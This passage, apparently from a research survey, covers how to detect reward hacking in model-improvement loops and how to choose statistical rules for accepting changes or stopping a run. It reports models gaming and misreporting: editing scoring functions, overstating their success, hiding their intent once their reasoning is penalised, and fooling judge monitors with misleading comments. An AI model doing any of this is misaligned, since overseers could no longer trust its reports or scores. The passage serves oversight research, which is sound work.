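All six runs contained exploitation, so these results measure recall and timing but not the false-alarm rate. The agent also examined finished runs, so it could already see the late responses. In a live run, it would have to recognize the shortcut while the shortcut was still uncommon, and the alarm would probably come later than the step the agent identified as the onset.

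### Why early outputs help

Suppose 2 percent of a model's early medical answers end with a warm wish for the patient, and 40 percent of its late answers do. A monitor that reads only one late answer has no reason to object to a polite ending. If it compares 50 early answers with 50 late ones, it sees about one such ending in the early group and 20 in the late group. The early answers are a useful baseline because the model wrote them before the score had much influence. The monitor can make this comparison without knowing which features the judge overrates.

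The CHERRL results don't isolate this advantage, because the detection agent also had tools and could read many more responses. Deshpande and colleagues' benchmark of coding exploits provides separate evidence. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) reports that the best model detected 63 percent of the exploits when it could compare examples and 45 percent when it could not.

Comparing early outputs with late ones won't reveal an exploit that was present from the start. When the outputs do differ, the reader still has to judge whether the change is a shortcut or a real improvement. For example, if late answers recommend seeing a doctor more often, the reader has to decide whether the patients described needed one.

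Natural exploits may be harder to find than those in CHERRL. Each CHERRL run had one added bias with a fixed bonus, and a text search could recognize the feature. An ordinary judge may have several weaker biases that overlap, so no single feature rises sharply. Wang and colleagues left combinations of biases for future work. The detection agent's tools also checked for signs of known shortcuts. Those checks would be less useful against exploits like the tidy but wrong arithmetic that fooled the judges in Zhou's experiment. Kezendirane cites evidence that monitors trained on exploits produced on request often miss those that arise during reinforcement learning.

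### Exploitation and honest failure

A model's score can be inflated by honest mistakes, without any exploit. An operator needs to know which has occurred, because more rounds may correct mistakes, while an exploit calls for a change to the scoring. Kezendirane tested whether monitors can tell the two apart.

The task was to match orders with delivery records. The agent's visible score was the fraction of orders on its list that it had marked complete, and it could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete without evidence. Suppose it has six orders and handles three correctly. It could then delete the other three, or it could enter wrong quantities for them by mistake and mark them complete. In both cases it gets a perfect score with only three orders handled correctly.

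Kezendirane labeled each episode by replaying the agent's actions and then undoing the suspected manipulation. Restoring the deleted orders lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.5, which shows that deleting them inflated it. The honest case has nothing to undo. The method labels behavior and can't show whether the agent meant to cheat.

Sixty episodes from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model included 14 attempts at exploitation and 35 honest failures. The monitors below received the full log with notes on what each action had changed. One prompt listed the two forbidden actions, and the other covered any action that raised the score without real progress.

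| Monitor | Exploits caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, any inflation | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Llama 8B, two named actions | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, any inflation | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two named actions | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Two fixed rules, no model | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

Changing the prompt made the small monitor miss fewer exploits but raise more false alarms, while the more capable Gemini model separated the two groups better. The size of Gemini's advantage is uncertain because there were only 14 exploits, and the 95 percent interval for its score of 0.80 runs from 0.66 to 0.93. The fixed rules did best because they check for the same two actions that define the labels.

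More evidence didn't always help. When the small monitor looked for the two named actions, adding the notes on what each action had changed raised its catches from 10 to 13 and its false alarms from 10 to 20.

Fixed rules can't catch an exploit that nobody has thought of, so Kezendirane scripted an exploit that neither the rules nor the prompts named. The agent added irrelevant orders to its list and completed them, which raised the completed fraction. Gemini flagged none of 25 such episodes. In an earlier set of episodes, Gemini usually described the extra work accurately but classified the episode as an unfinished task.

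Given the plain log, the small monitor flagged all 25 exploits and none of the 25 honest look-alikes, but its explanations described actions that had never happened, such as the removal of required orders. An operator should check the stated reason before trusting an alarm, because a monitor that is right by accident may fail on the next exploit.

### False alarms in large audits

Monitors have done well on a larger collection of real agent logs. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI systems, released MALT, a set of logs in which human reviewers had labeled misbehavior. The best monitors caught around 80 to 90 percent of the bad runs at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the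 reward hacking. All the auditors flagged a run in which OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its work so that every submission passed.

A false-alarm rate of 5 percent can still overwhelm the people who review the alarms. Suppose an auditor reads 62,000 logs, of which 2,000 contain reward hacking. Even if it catches all 2,000, it will also wrongly flag 5 percent of the other 60,000, which adds 3,000 false alarms.

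Exploitation may also be rarer than that. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes the development of a 35-billion-parameter agent model, whose latest audit confirmed four cases of reward hacking in 4,352 logs. An auditor with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would have raised about 217 false alarms on the same logs. All four cases came from repeated attempts at the same task, which pointed to a defect in that task. Grouping alarms by task before anyone reads them could therefore save a lot of work.

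*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of 8,600 real coding sessions. The rate could be much higher in a refinement loop because the loop keeps selecting whatever scores well.

These rates also depend on what counts as a hack. The audit for Occamy-1.0 required a specific action with a causal link to the evaluation. The standard prompt in *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, also covers flattering evaluators and deliberately underperforming. A threshold tuned under the broad definition may flag many cases that the narrow one excludes.

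Hall and Thompson conclude that their auditors are not good enough when it is vital to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. A loop operator often needs only that estimate. If the auditor's error rates are known, then:

share of exploiting outputs = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

If a detector catches 90 percent of exploiting outputs and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, a rise in flagged outputs from 7 to 22 percent means exploitation has grown from about 2 to 20 percent of outputs. This calculation assumes both error rates stay constant, so people need to recheck a sample of flagged and unflagged outputs as the style of the outputs changes.

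An alarm is quicker to check when it identifies specific commands. In HackBench, a test set in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), every command in the log of an automated research run is numbered, and the monitor must identify which ones were exploits. A reviewer can then check the flagged commands instead of reading the whole log.

Training a model to be a better auditor can lead it to raise false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor model with a score for each investigation, and it learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Basing the reward on comparisons between pairs of investigations worked better. The training also had to include models with nothing hidden to keep false alarms rare.

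### Evidence missing from the log

A log may lack facts that a reader needs. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model tried to identify reward hacking from the task description, the agent's log and the final result. It missed 65 percent of the exploits and flagged 62.5 percent of the honest runs, which is worse than guessing. The sample was small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but they differ sharply from the MALT results.

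The agent's log shows what the agent attempted, but operators need the grader's code to tell whether the attempt could affect the score, and the grading record to tell whether it did. For example, an agent might edit a test file that the grader never uses, or change a harmless-looking setting that the grader reads. Operators should therefore save the grader's code and its inputs for every round along with the agent's log.

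Long logs and persuasive accounts can also mislead the models that review them. Kezendirane cites work by Martin and Roger in which leading monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents that left about 1,300 transcripts. METR spent roughly $400,000 on model use for the analysis and found that one of the models it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

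Rerunning a submission avoids relying on the agent's account, but it can miss reward hacks. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an audit that reran submissions on held-out data. The median difference between the original and held-out scores was 0.01 for the reward hacks that passed the audit, compared with 0.08 for those it flagged. If an exploit works equally well on new data, someone has to read the code to find it.

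### Cutting the reasoning short

A model may use an exploit without ever mentioning it in its written reasoning. For instance, it can use a leaked answer and still write out a plausible derivation. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2026), Xinpeng Wang, Joshi and colleagues look for such cases by measuring how much reasoning the model needs.

The test cuts off the model's reasoning at several points, forces it to answer immediately, and scores each answer with the loop's own check. If an answer passes after a small part of the reasoning, the rest probably contributed little. In this invented example, two models end with the same pass rate.

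| Share of reasoning kept | Model that solves the problems | Model that uses leaked answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 80% |
| 25% | 15% | 85% |
| 50% | 40% | 90% |
| 75% | 70% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

The area under the curve is 0.43 for the first model and 0.88 for the second. A monitor that read only the finished reasoning might find nothing wrong with either.

A high area can indicate exploitation, but it can also occur on problems that are easy for the model and need little reasoning. As a loop improves a model, more problems become easy, so the area can rise without any exploitation. The test is more informative on problems known to require several steps. It can miss exploits that themselves require reasoning, such as working out how to alter a test file. It also needs an automatic check of the answer, so it suits mathematics and code better than essays.

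### Exploits written into prompts

Loops that optimize prompts are easier to inspect, because whatever they learn has to be in the prompt text. For example, the stock preamble in Wahi's document-review loop was an explicit instruction anyone could have read. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tests how far this advantage extends.

The experiments used GEPA, a method in which one language model rewrites another's instructions after reading its outputs and scores. The scoring was deliberately flawed. In one task, half the multiple-choice questions contained a hint at a wrong answer, and the scoring rewarded the model for following the hint. In another, it rewarded agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user trusted AI. In a word puzzle, the model had to criticize its own solution, and a grader that read the criticism might then give the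 solution a lower score.

For comparison, Biddulph and Carroll trained the same model on these tasks with reinforcement learning. When exploitation was frequent, a monitor reading the optimized prompts detected the exploit more consistently than one reading the trained models' reasoning. The prompts described the exploits in detail, while the reasoning usually mentioned them only in passing.

The comparison favors prompts in some ways, because the researchers chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning, and in most runs they told the optimizer to look for exploits. They report that prompts seemed easier to monitor even without that instruction. They also measured only recall, so it is unclear how often the monitor would flag a harmless prompt.

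A readable exploit is also easier to remove. Another language model deleted the exploitative instructions and kept the rest, which lowered the proxy score but reduced exploitation and raised the true reward. This edit relied on knowing which exploit to look for, so an operator would first have to recognize the problem. A short round of prompt optimization could also be used to find flaws in a score before training a model on it, since reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as prompt optimization.

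### Using the signal in training

A monitor's alarms become less informative once a loop starts avoiding them. If alarms reduce the reward, the model can raise its reward either by giving up the exploit or by making it harder to notice, and the reward alone doesn't show which happened. This applies to monitors that read text as well as to the activation monitors discussed earlier. Budgeted audits are safer when they use a strong check of the answer itself, because that check can catch a wrong answer even when the model hides its intention.

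*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained at OpenAI with a penalty on its written reasoning learned to hide its intent while still exploiting the reward. Someone counting admissions of exploitation in the logs would have seen fewer of them and might have let the run continue. Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong optimization pressure on a model's written reasoning.

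Models can also learn to make an exploit look innocent. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studied monitors that influence training on programming tasks. The models fooled language model judges with simple tricks, such as explanations that may not have matched the code, and comments or print statements that made overwriting a test seem justified. With idealized monitors, higher accuracy led to better models after training, but realistic monitors did worse than expected for their accuracy, probably because a real judge repeats the same mistakes and the model can learn to exploit them.

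Removing exploits by hand can have a similar effect. If an operator deletes an exploit from a prompt and restarts the loop with the same flawed score, the score still rewards the optimizer for finding it again, and the versions that survive will be those the operator doesn't recognize. The operator can remove this incentive by correcting the score.

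## Rules for accepting a change or stopping the loop

An operator has to decide whether to accept a change or stop the loop using noisy readings from gold scores, judges, hidden tests and monitors. A loop that rewrites prompts or programs can test each change before adopting it. Reinforcement learning makes too many small updates to test one by one, so the operator checks the model at intervals and decides whether to continue. In both cases, a rule that works for a single decision can fail badly over hundreds of decisions.

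### Fixed counts, patience and thresholds

The simplest rule stops the loop after a preset number of rounds. It needs no measurements, and in Shrivastava's experiment a limit of three rounds saved more than a rule that monitored the text. But the right number has to come from earlier runs, and it can change with the task, the generator or the scorer.

A patience rule stops the loop after a set number of consecutive checks without a new best score. Suppose the true gold score rises by 0.5 points between checks, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. The second measurement will be lower than the first 43 percent of the time, so stopping at the first decline would end many loops that are still improving. With a patience of three, the chance that none of the next three measurements beats the first is about 14 percent. The same risk returns after every new best, and a new best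 is often a lucky measurement that is hard to beat. More patience reduces false stops but lets the loop run longer after a real decline begins.

A threshold rule stops the loop when some quantity, such as the gap between proxy and gold scores, passes a limit. Suppose the true gap stays at 0.7, the limit is 1.0, and each measurement of the gap has a standard error of 0.2. A single check gives a false alarm about 7 percent of the time. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 75 percent.

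### Why repeated testing inflates error

Retesting a comparison each time data is added causes a similar problem. Suppose an operator compares two equally good versions, adds examples in batches, and tests for a difference at the 5 percent level after each batch. The chance of a false finding is 5 percent with one test, about 14 percent with five evenly spaced tests, and about 25 percent with twenty. If the operator never stopped testing, a false finding would eventually be certain.

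Most loops that edit prompts or code do not test at all and simply keep a change if the score goes up. More elaborate searches keep an archive of varied candidates or balance several goals. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that these methods still select on measured scores, so the changes they accept can overfit or damage earlier abilities. (A harness is the set of prompts, tools and code around a language model.)

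*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often the keep-if-better rule accepts edits that don't help. Small Qwen2.5 models solved mathematics problems while another model proposed edits to their instructions. The loop scored every edit on the same 40 questions, and a separate set of 120 questions showed whether the accepted edits had helped. When the models' answers were randomly sampled and no large improvement was available, the rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and between 72 and 100 percent of them brought no improvement on the separate questions. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, while the average changes for the two larger models were within the noise.

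### The Statistical Gödel Machine

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for learning systems, because engineers know their performance only from noisy tests. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test and limit the chance of error over the whole run. Their procedure has five steps:

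1. Propose changes and, optionally, screen them on development data.
2. Choose one candidate and freeze it, together with the current version, the score, the sampling method and the test.
3. Open a numbered attempt and reserve part of the error budget for it before seeing any results.
4. Score both versions on the same freshly drawn examples. Adopt the candidate if it passes the test, and otherwise keep the current version.
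5. Record the result and the budget spent, even if the attempt failed or crashed.

The budget is the acceptable chance of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement. With a budget of 5 percent, attempt k can receive:

α = 0.05 ÷ (k(k + 1))

The first attempt then gets 2.5 percent, the second 0.83 percent and the tenth 0.045 percent. Because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the shares add up to at most 5 percent, however many attempts there are. Failed attempts use up their shares too, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

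If the candidate in attempt k is no better than the current version, the test passes it with probability at most α, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The chance of at least one false adoption is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is within the budget. This bound doesn't require the attempts to be independent, and they aren't, because each candidate depends on what the loop adopted before. So, with 95 percent probability, the true value of the score never falls from one adopted version to the next. The guarantee doesn't ensure that the loop will adopt anything.

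Each decision needs fresh test examples. An operator can reuse a fixed pool by drawing new random examples from it after freezing the candidate, but the guarantee then covers only performance on that pool. AIRA2 likewise reserved some of its labeled data solely for choosing the final submission. The loop must also be unable to change the evaluator, the test or the record of the budget. Srikanth and colleagues' agent would have violated this condition by patching a scoring script.

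### A test that allows early looks

A test based on betting lets an operator stop as soon as the result is clear, without the inflated error rate that repeatedly checking the results normally causes.

In ZayxShawn's version, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1. The test ignores examples that the candidate and the current version both get right or both get wrong. On each remaining example, the gambler bets half the current wealth on the candidate. The bet multiplies wealth by 1.5 if the candidate is right and by 0.5 if the current version is right. The loop adopts the candidate if wealth reaches 20.

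If the candidate is no better, these bets are fair at best, so the gambler's expected wealth can't exceed 1 under any plan for when to stop. If wealth reached 20 more than 5 percent of the time, a gambler who stopped at that point would have an expected wealth above 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. So the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent, no matter how often the operator looks, a result called Ville's inequality. For an error level of α, the threshold is 1/α, which is 2,200 at the tenth attempt under the schedule above.

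With a stake of one half, eight wins in a row raise wealth above 20, but a loss cancels nearly two wins. Wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63 percent of the disagreements. A smaller stake can reveal a smaller advantage, but wealth grows more slowly. Wu and colleagues divide the starting wealth among several stakes in their main experiment because nobody knows the size of the advantage beforehand.

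ZayxShawn tested the betting rule in loops that began with one deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was a large real improvement. The keep-if-better rule accepted about three edits per run, and 30 to 42 percent of them were useless or harmful. The betting rule accepted only the real improvement in all five runs at each model size, and used about 18 percent fewer evaluations. A paired test with a fixed number of questions made the same choices. When ZayxShawn made the initial instruction less harmful, the betting rule gained 14 points and keep-if-better gained 18, because the betting rule missed some of the smaller improvements.

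The betting rule limits the chance of wrongly accepting each candidate, but not the chance of doing so at least once in the whole run. If a loop tests 100 useless candidates at the 5 percent level, it may adopt up to five on average. The experiments also reused the same 40 questions in every round. A candidate that had adapted to those questions could pass the test without being better in general, and Ville's inequality would not prevent this.

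### How many examples a test needs

A simpler test fixes the number of pairs, n, in advance. If each score is between 0 and 1, the test adopts the candidate when its average advantage exceeds √(2 ln(1/α)/n). A candidate with a true advantage of μ will have a measured advantage of at least μ − √(2 ln(1/β)/n) with probability 1 − β. Combining the two conditions gives a sufficient number of pairs:

n > (2/μ²)(√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

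Here β is the chance of missing the improvement. For a true gain of 0.05, or 5 percentage points, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.2:

n > 800 × (1.731 + 1.269)² ≈ 7,200

The table shows how the number grows for smaller gains and later attempts, with β still at 0.2.

| True gain | One test at α = 0.05 | Tenth attempt | Hundredth attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1,800 | 3,300 | 4,500 |
| 5 points | 7,200 | 13,100 | 18,200 |
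| 1 point | 180,000 | 327,000 | 454,000 |

The number of pairs needed depends much more on the size of the gain than on the number of attempts. Halving the gain quadruples the number needed, while going from the tenth attempt to the hundredth adds only about 40 percent.

These numbers are enough for this test, but other tests can need far fewer examples because this one allows for the largest possible variation in the scores. Suppose two versions disagree on 15 percent of examples, with the candidate right on 10 percent and the current version right on 5 percent. An exact test that counts only the disagreements can detect this 5-point gain with roughly 400 pairs at α = 0.05, or a little over 1,000 at the tenth attempt. An operator with a small test set should therefore consider other tests before giving up on testing.

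### What the method prevented and what it cost

Wu and colleagues first tried their method on a small problem where they could calculate the true effect of every change. A program integrated 36 functions numerically, and each proposed change altered how finely it divided the interval. The score was the share of functions it integrated within a set tolerance. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. They screened each change by comparing the program with and without it on eight examples. Under the stricter rules, they then ran a betting test on the changes that passed.

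| Rule | Runs that adopted a non-improving change | Final share solved | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Separate 5% test for each change | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

The full method prevented every false adoption, but it used almost nine times as many evaluations as screening and raised the final score by less than two points. Dividing the error budget across the run worked no better than testing each change separately at the 5 percent level. With a stricter tolerance, screening alone made no errors and matched the full method's final score with about a third of the evaluations.

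In simulations with noisier comparisons, the full method wrongly adopted a change in at most 0.2 percent of runs, compared with 3 to 4 percent for separate tests. However, nearly all the errors it prevented were adoptions of changes that had no effect, and it also rejected more real improvements. When the largest available gain was 0.10, it raised the final score by only about 0.03, compared with 0.12 for separate tests.

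The shrinking budget partly explains these missed improvements. With at most 512 observations, the betting test in these simulations detected a gain of 0.10 in 29 percent of cases when run at the 5 percent level, but at the tenth attempt it detected the same gain in only 5 percent of cases. No test could have detected it in more than 15 percent of cases at that attempt with the same data. Wu and colleagues also prove that, under conditions that these simulations meet, a loop with a shrinking budget and a fixed limit on data per attempt eventually stops adopting changes. A long run therefore needs more data per attempt as it goes on.

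Another test applied the method to a real image classifier, using 25,000 paired draws for each decision. The first candidate improved accuracy by 11.9 points in the confirmation test, and the loop adopted it. The second had gained 0.4 points on development data, but in the confirmation test it alone was right on 401 draws and the current version alone was right on 405, so the loop kept the current version. On separate images, the rejected candidate was only 0.04 points better. The method worked as intended here, but two decisions are too few to estimate its error rate over a long run.

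### Certifying a flawed score

The guarantee applies to the score that the operator declares in advance. If that score is a biased judge's rating, the method will certify a real increase in the rating even if the increase comes entirely from exploitation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that accounting for error budgets cannot fix a misspecified objective.

An exploit may even pass more easily than a real improvement, because it can raise the score by more. In Wahi's document-review loop, the stock preamble raised the pass rate by 57 points without improving precision. By the formula above, a test at α = 0.05 would need only about 56 pairs for an 80 percent chance of confirming that gain. The test guards against the noise term in a judge's score but not the bias term.

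To detect exploitation, the operator has to run the test on a gold score, which can be very expensive. At 7,200 pairs, confirming one change would take 14,400 human ratings. It is cheaper to check individual changes with hidden tests and occasionally use the gold score to compare the current version with a much older one. The accumulated gain should be larger than the gain from any single change, so this comparison needs fewer pairs.

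### Acceptance rules from 2026

Later work tries to make acceptance rules less cautious or to cover problems that the original method leaves out. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) proposes a rule that accounts for how changing an agent can also change the situations it meets. The rule takes a lower bound on the candidate's advantage, subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the two versions' score distributions, and accepts the change if the result is above a small negative tolerance. Sengupta doesn't prove that the combined rule is safe, and notes that it may reject changes indefinitely. Sengupta left the rule out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run.

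An average score can also hide damage to tasks the agent already handles well. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets two conditions: the change must help enough on failed tasks, and results on previously successful tasks must not move too much. Suppose an agent fails 10 percent of its tasks, and the rule allows an average change of 5 points on the other 90 percent. Those tasks could lower the overall score by 4.5 points, so improvement on the failed tasks must raise it by more than 4.5 points plus a margin for measurement error.

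This rule rejects every candidate once the agent's failure rate is low enough. If the agent fails only 5 percent of its tasks, fixing all of them would add 5 points. The change allowed on the other tasks could lower the score by 4.75 points, so with a 2-point margin for error, no candidate can pass, even one that is a real improvement. Cai and colleagues show that a rule based on each candidate's measured losses, rather than the largest allowed loss, can still accept improvements past that point. When a loop stops accepting changes, the operator should therefore check whether the generator has stopped producing improvements or the rule has become impossible to satisfy.

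In November, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) introduced TRUST, which allows some bad changes but limits the expected share of adopted changes that reduce performance by at least a set amount. The Statistical Gödel Machine instead limits the chance of adopting even one change that isn't an improvement. TRUST also uses a language model to allocate more of the error budget to promising candidates. The guarantee holds even if the model allocates the budget badly, but it requires the operator to set a large enough correction for reused validation data, and there is no established way to estimate that correction.

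Gao, Qi and Cui compared several rules on three benchmarks with two language models, using 200 validation examples and 30 rounds. The table shows results averaged over the six combinations of benchmark and model.

| Rule | Final gain (points) | Adopted changes that did not help | Helpful proposals adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if better | 23.6 | 46% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1% | 8% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
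| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 3% | 14% |

The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine adopted only three changes across all their runs. The Hoeffding test, the fixed-size test behind the sample-size formula, would require a measured gain of 19 points to adopt a change, even with all 200 examples and an error level of 2.5 percent.

The keep-if-better rule finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST on average, and ahead of it in two of the six settings, even though almost half the changes it adopted were useless or harmful. It adopted many more of the helpful proposals than TRUST did, which made up for most of its mistakes. But its scores fell more along the way. Its maximum drop averaged 5.0 points, compared with less than 0.1 for TRUST. A cautious rule is therefore most valuable when a temporary decline is harmful or hard to reverse.

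TRUST's measured error rate was also much lower than the limit it guarantees. With the settings used, the guarantee allowed an average of up to 30 percent of adopted changes to lose 10 points or more. That limit is too loose to reassure most operators, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

A loop can also make its own tests less reliable by repeatedly making its models more flexible. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider a learner that fits polynomials and may raise their degree whenever this improves its results on limited data. Each increase can look worthwhile, but the learner may end up with too many possible models to tell apart using the data it has. Their rule requires a minimum gain on independent validation data and caps the complexity of the models that the loop can reach. The cap serves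 the same purpose as limiting the feedback from each query to a hidden test.

### Testing for a decline

The betting test can also monitor a loop that makes too many updates to approve individually. The operator saves a version with a good gold score and compares it with the current version on fresh examples at each check. This time the gambler bets on the saved version. As long as the current version remains at least as good, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, however many checks there are. Reaching 20 is therefore a reason to stop the loop, and the operator chooses the false-alarm rate for the whole run in advance.

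However, the gambler loses money while the loop is improving. If the current version wins 30 of 50 disagreements, a gambler who stakes half their wealth each time is left with about three millionths of the original amount. Only a long decline would then trigger the alarm. The operator can avoid this by periodically saving a newer version and starting a new series of bets, with a share of the error budget for each series. Using a newer saved version also lets the operator detect a decline from a recent peak, which a comparison with an old and much weaker version would miss.

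### Stopping from a bound on the proxy's error

In some cases, theory can determine a stopping point without gold measurements during the run. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives one from a limit on how much the proxy can differ from the true reward.

A policy can be represented as a vector of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. Its total reward is the sum of each frequency multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. A reward function is therefore a direction in the same space, and the policy earns more by moving in that direction. The disagreement between two reward functions is the angle θ between their directions, after removing any differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies.

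Training first moves the policy almost straight along the proxy's direction. Eventually the policy reaches the edge of what is possible, since an agent can't take every rewarding action all the time. It then has to move along that edge, at an angle to the proxy's direction. The proxy score still rises, but more slowly for the same distance moved, and the true reward may start to fall.

Suppose the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy. The proxy then rises at cos φ times its maximum rate. The true reward could lie up to θ further away, at an angle of φ + θ from the movement, and it falls if that angle exceeds 90 degrees. This is possible exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ, which gives the stopping rule:

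stop when (rise in proxy ÷ distance moved) < sin θ × (maximum rise per unit of distance)

If θ is 10 degrees, training can continue until the proxy's rate of increase falls to 17 percent of its maximum, but if θ is 30 degrees, training has to stop at 50 percent. If this rate only falls during training, the rule picks the policy with the best worst-case true reward among those the run passes through.

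That caution can prevent real improvement. Suppose θ is 30 degrees and the policy is moving at 70 degrees to the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward is at 100 degrees to the policy's direction and falls slowly. But it could be at 40 degrees and rising at 77 percent of its maximum rate. The rule stops in both cases because they can't be distinguished from the proxy alone.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of 30,400 experiments without the rule, and in none with it. However, stopping early reduced the true reward by an average of 10 to 44 percent, depending on the environment. Losses were smaller when the angle was small. If the true angle is larger than the operator's limit, the protection can fail completely.

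The rule is hard to apply to a language model because the number of possible situations is enormous and estimates of the frequencies would be noisy. The operator also needs a limit on θ, which may require gold measurements before the run. Still, the theorem suggests that the proxy's gain per unit of movement is a better signal than distance alone.

### Predicting onset before training

Frequent checks cost money and use up the error budget, so it helps to know when exploitation is likely to begin. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, October 2026) presents a method for predicting this before a training run starts. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's responses exploit the reward, which is much later than the first exploit.

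The simulator tracks probabilities instead of training a language model. For each programming problem, it stores the probability that the model will answer correctly, exploit a loophole or do something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of responses and updates these probabilities for all the problems, including those not in the batch. It estimates the size of the updates from a few real training runs. Repeating the simulation gives a range of points at which exploitation might begin.

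Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict onsets for eight new training setups with a 4-billion-parameter model. The median prediction was off by 11.3 percent on average. Using five real runs of each setup to predict the others gave an error of 23.5 percent, because onset varied widely between repeated runs. The simulator also ranked the setups well by median onset, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual ranks.

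A model that exploited the reward more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. Generating more responses per problem and starting with the easiest problems each tended to make onset earlier. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems, which delayed onset in real training by an average of 97 percent compared with four standard orderings.

The early end of the predicted range for onset is more useful than the median for scheduling checks. Suppose the median onset is step 200, the 20th percentile is step 150, and the operator can run 20 checks. A reasonable plan is to check every 30 steps through step 90, then every 10 steps through step 260. The frequent checks should begin well before step 150, because one run in five will reach onset by then and exploitation will already be spreading. The sparse checks before that are still necessary in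 case the prediction is wrong.

The method needs earlier runs in the same environment and a detector that can label the exploits in them. The experiments covered two known loopholes and two small Qwen3 models. The simulation would not include a loophole that never appeared in the earlier runs, so a late predicted onset is no reason to stop looking for new exploits.

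## What a false stop costs and what a rollback must undo

A statistical rule can limit how often an operator stops a loop by mistake, but the right limit depends on the consequences of that mistake. The operator also has work to do after stopping, because an exploit can survive in places that restoring an earlier version doesn't change.

### When an alarm justifies stopping

Let p be the probability that a loop is exploiting its metric, L the loss from continuing if it is, and G the gain forgone by stopping if it isn't. Continuing has an expected loss of pL, and stopping has an expected loss of (1 − p)G. Stopping is the better choice when:

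p > G ÷ (G + L)

Suppose that stopping a healthy loop gives up 2 points of gold score, and continuing an exploiting one loses 6. Stopping is then better when the probability of exploitation is above 2 ÷ (2 + 6), or 25 percent, so the operator should sometimes stop a loop that is probably still improving.

The size of L depends on what happens before the next check. If the operator saves every version, releases none of them and checks again in ten steps, exploitation wastes ten steps of computing. If each version goes straight to users, L includes any harm to them.

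How far an alarm raises p depends on how common exploitation is. In the best-of-N trials by Gui and colleagues, capping the number of samples clearly helped in 9 of 130, or 6.9 percent. Among 1,000 such trials, the same imaginary detector, with 90 percent recall and a 10 percent false-alarm rate, would flag 62 of the 69 where capping clearly helped and 93 of the other 931, so only 40 percent of its alarms would be right. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, by contrast, 73.8 percent of the GPU kernel optimizations raised the visible score without a real gain.

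| Share of cases that are bad | Alarms that are right | Cases without an alarm that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 73.8% | 96% | 24% |

With a threshold of 25 percent, an alarm justifies stopping in both settings. But in the second setting, a loop that has raised no alarm is only just below the threshold. If L were slightly larger, the operator should stop every loop whether or not the alarm sounds, which would mean that the score needs replacing.

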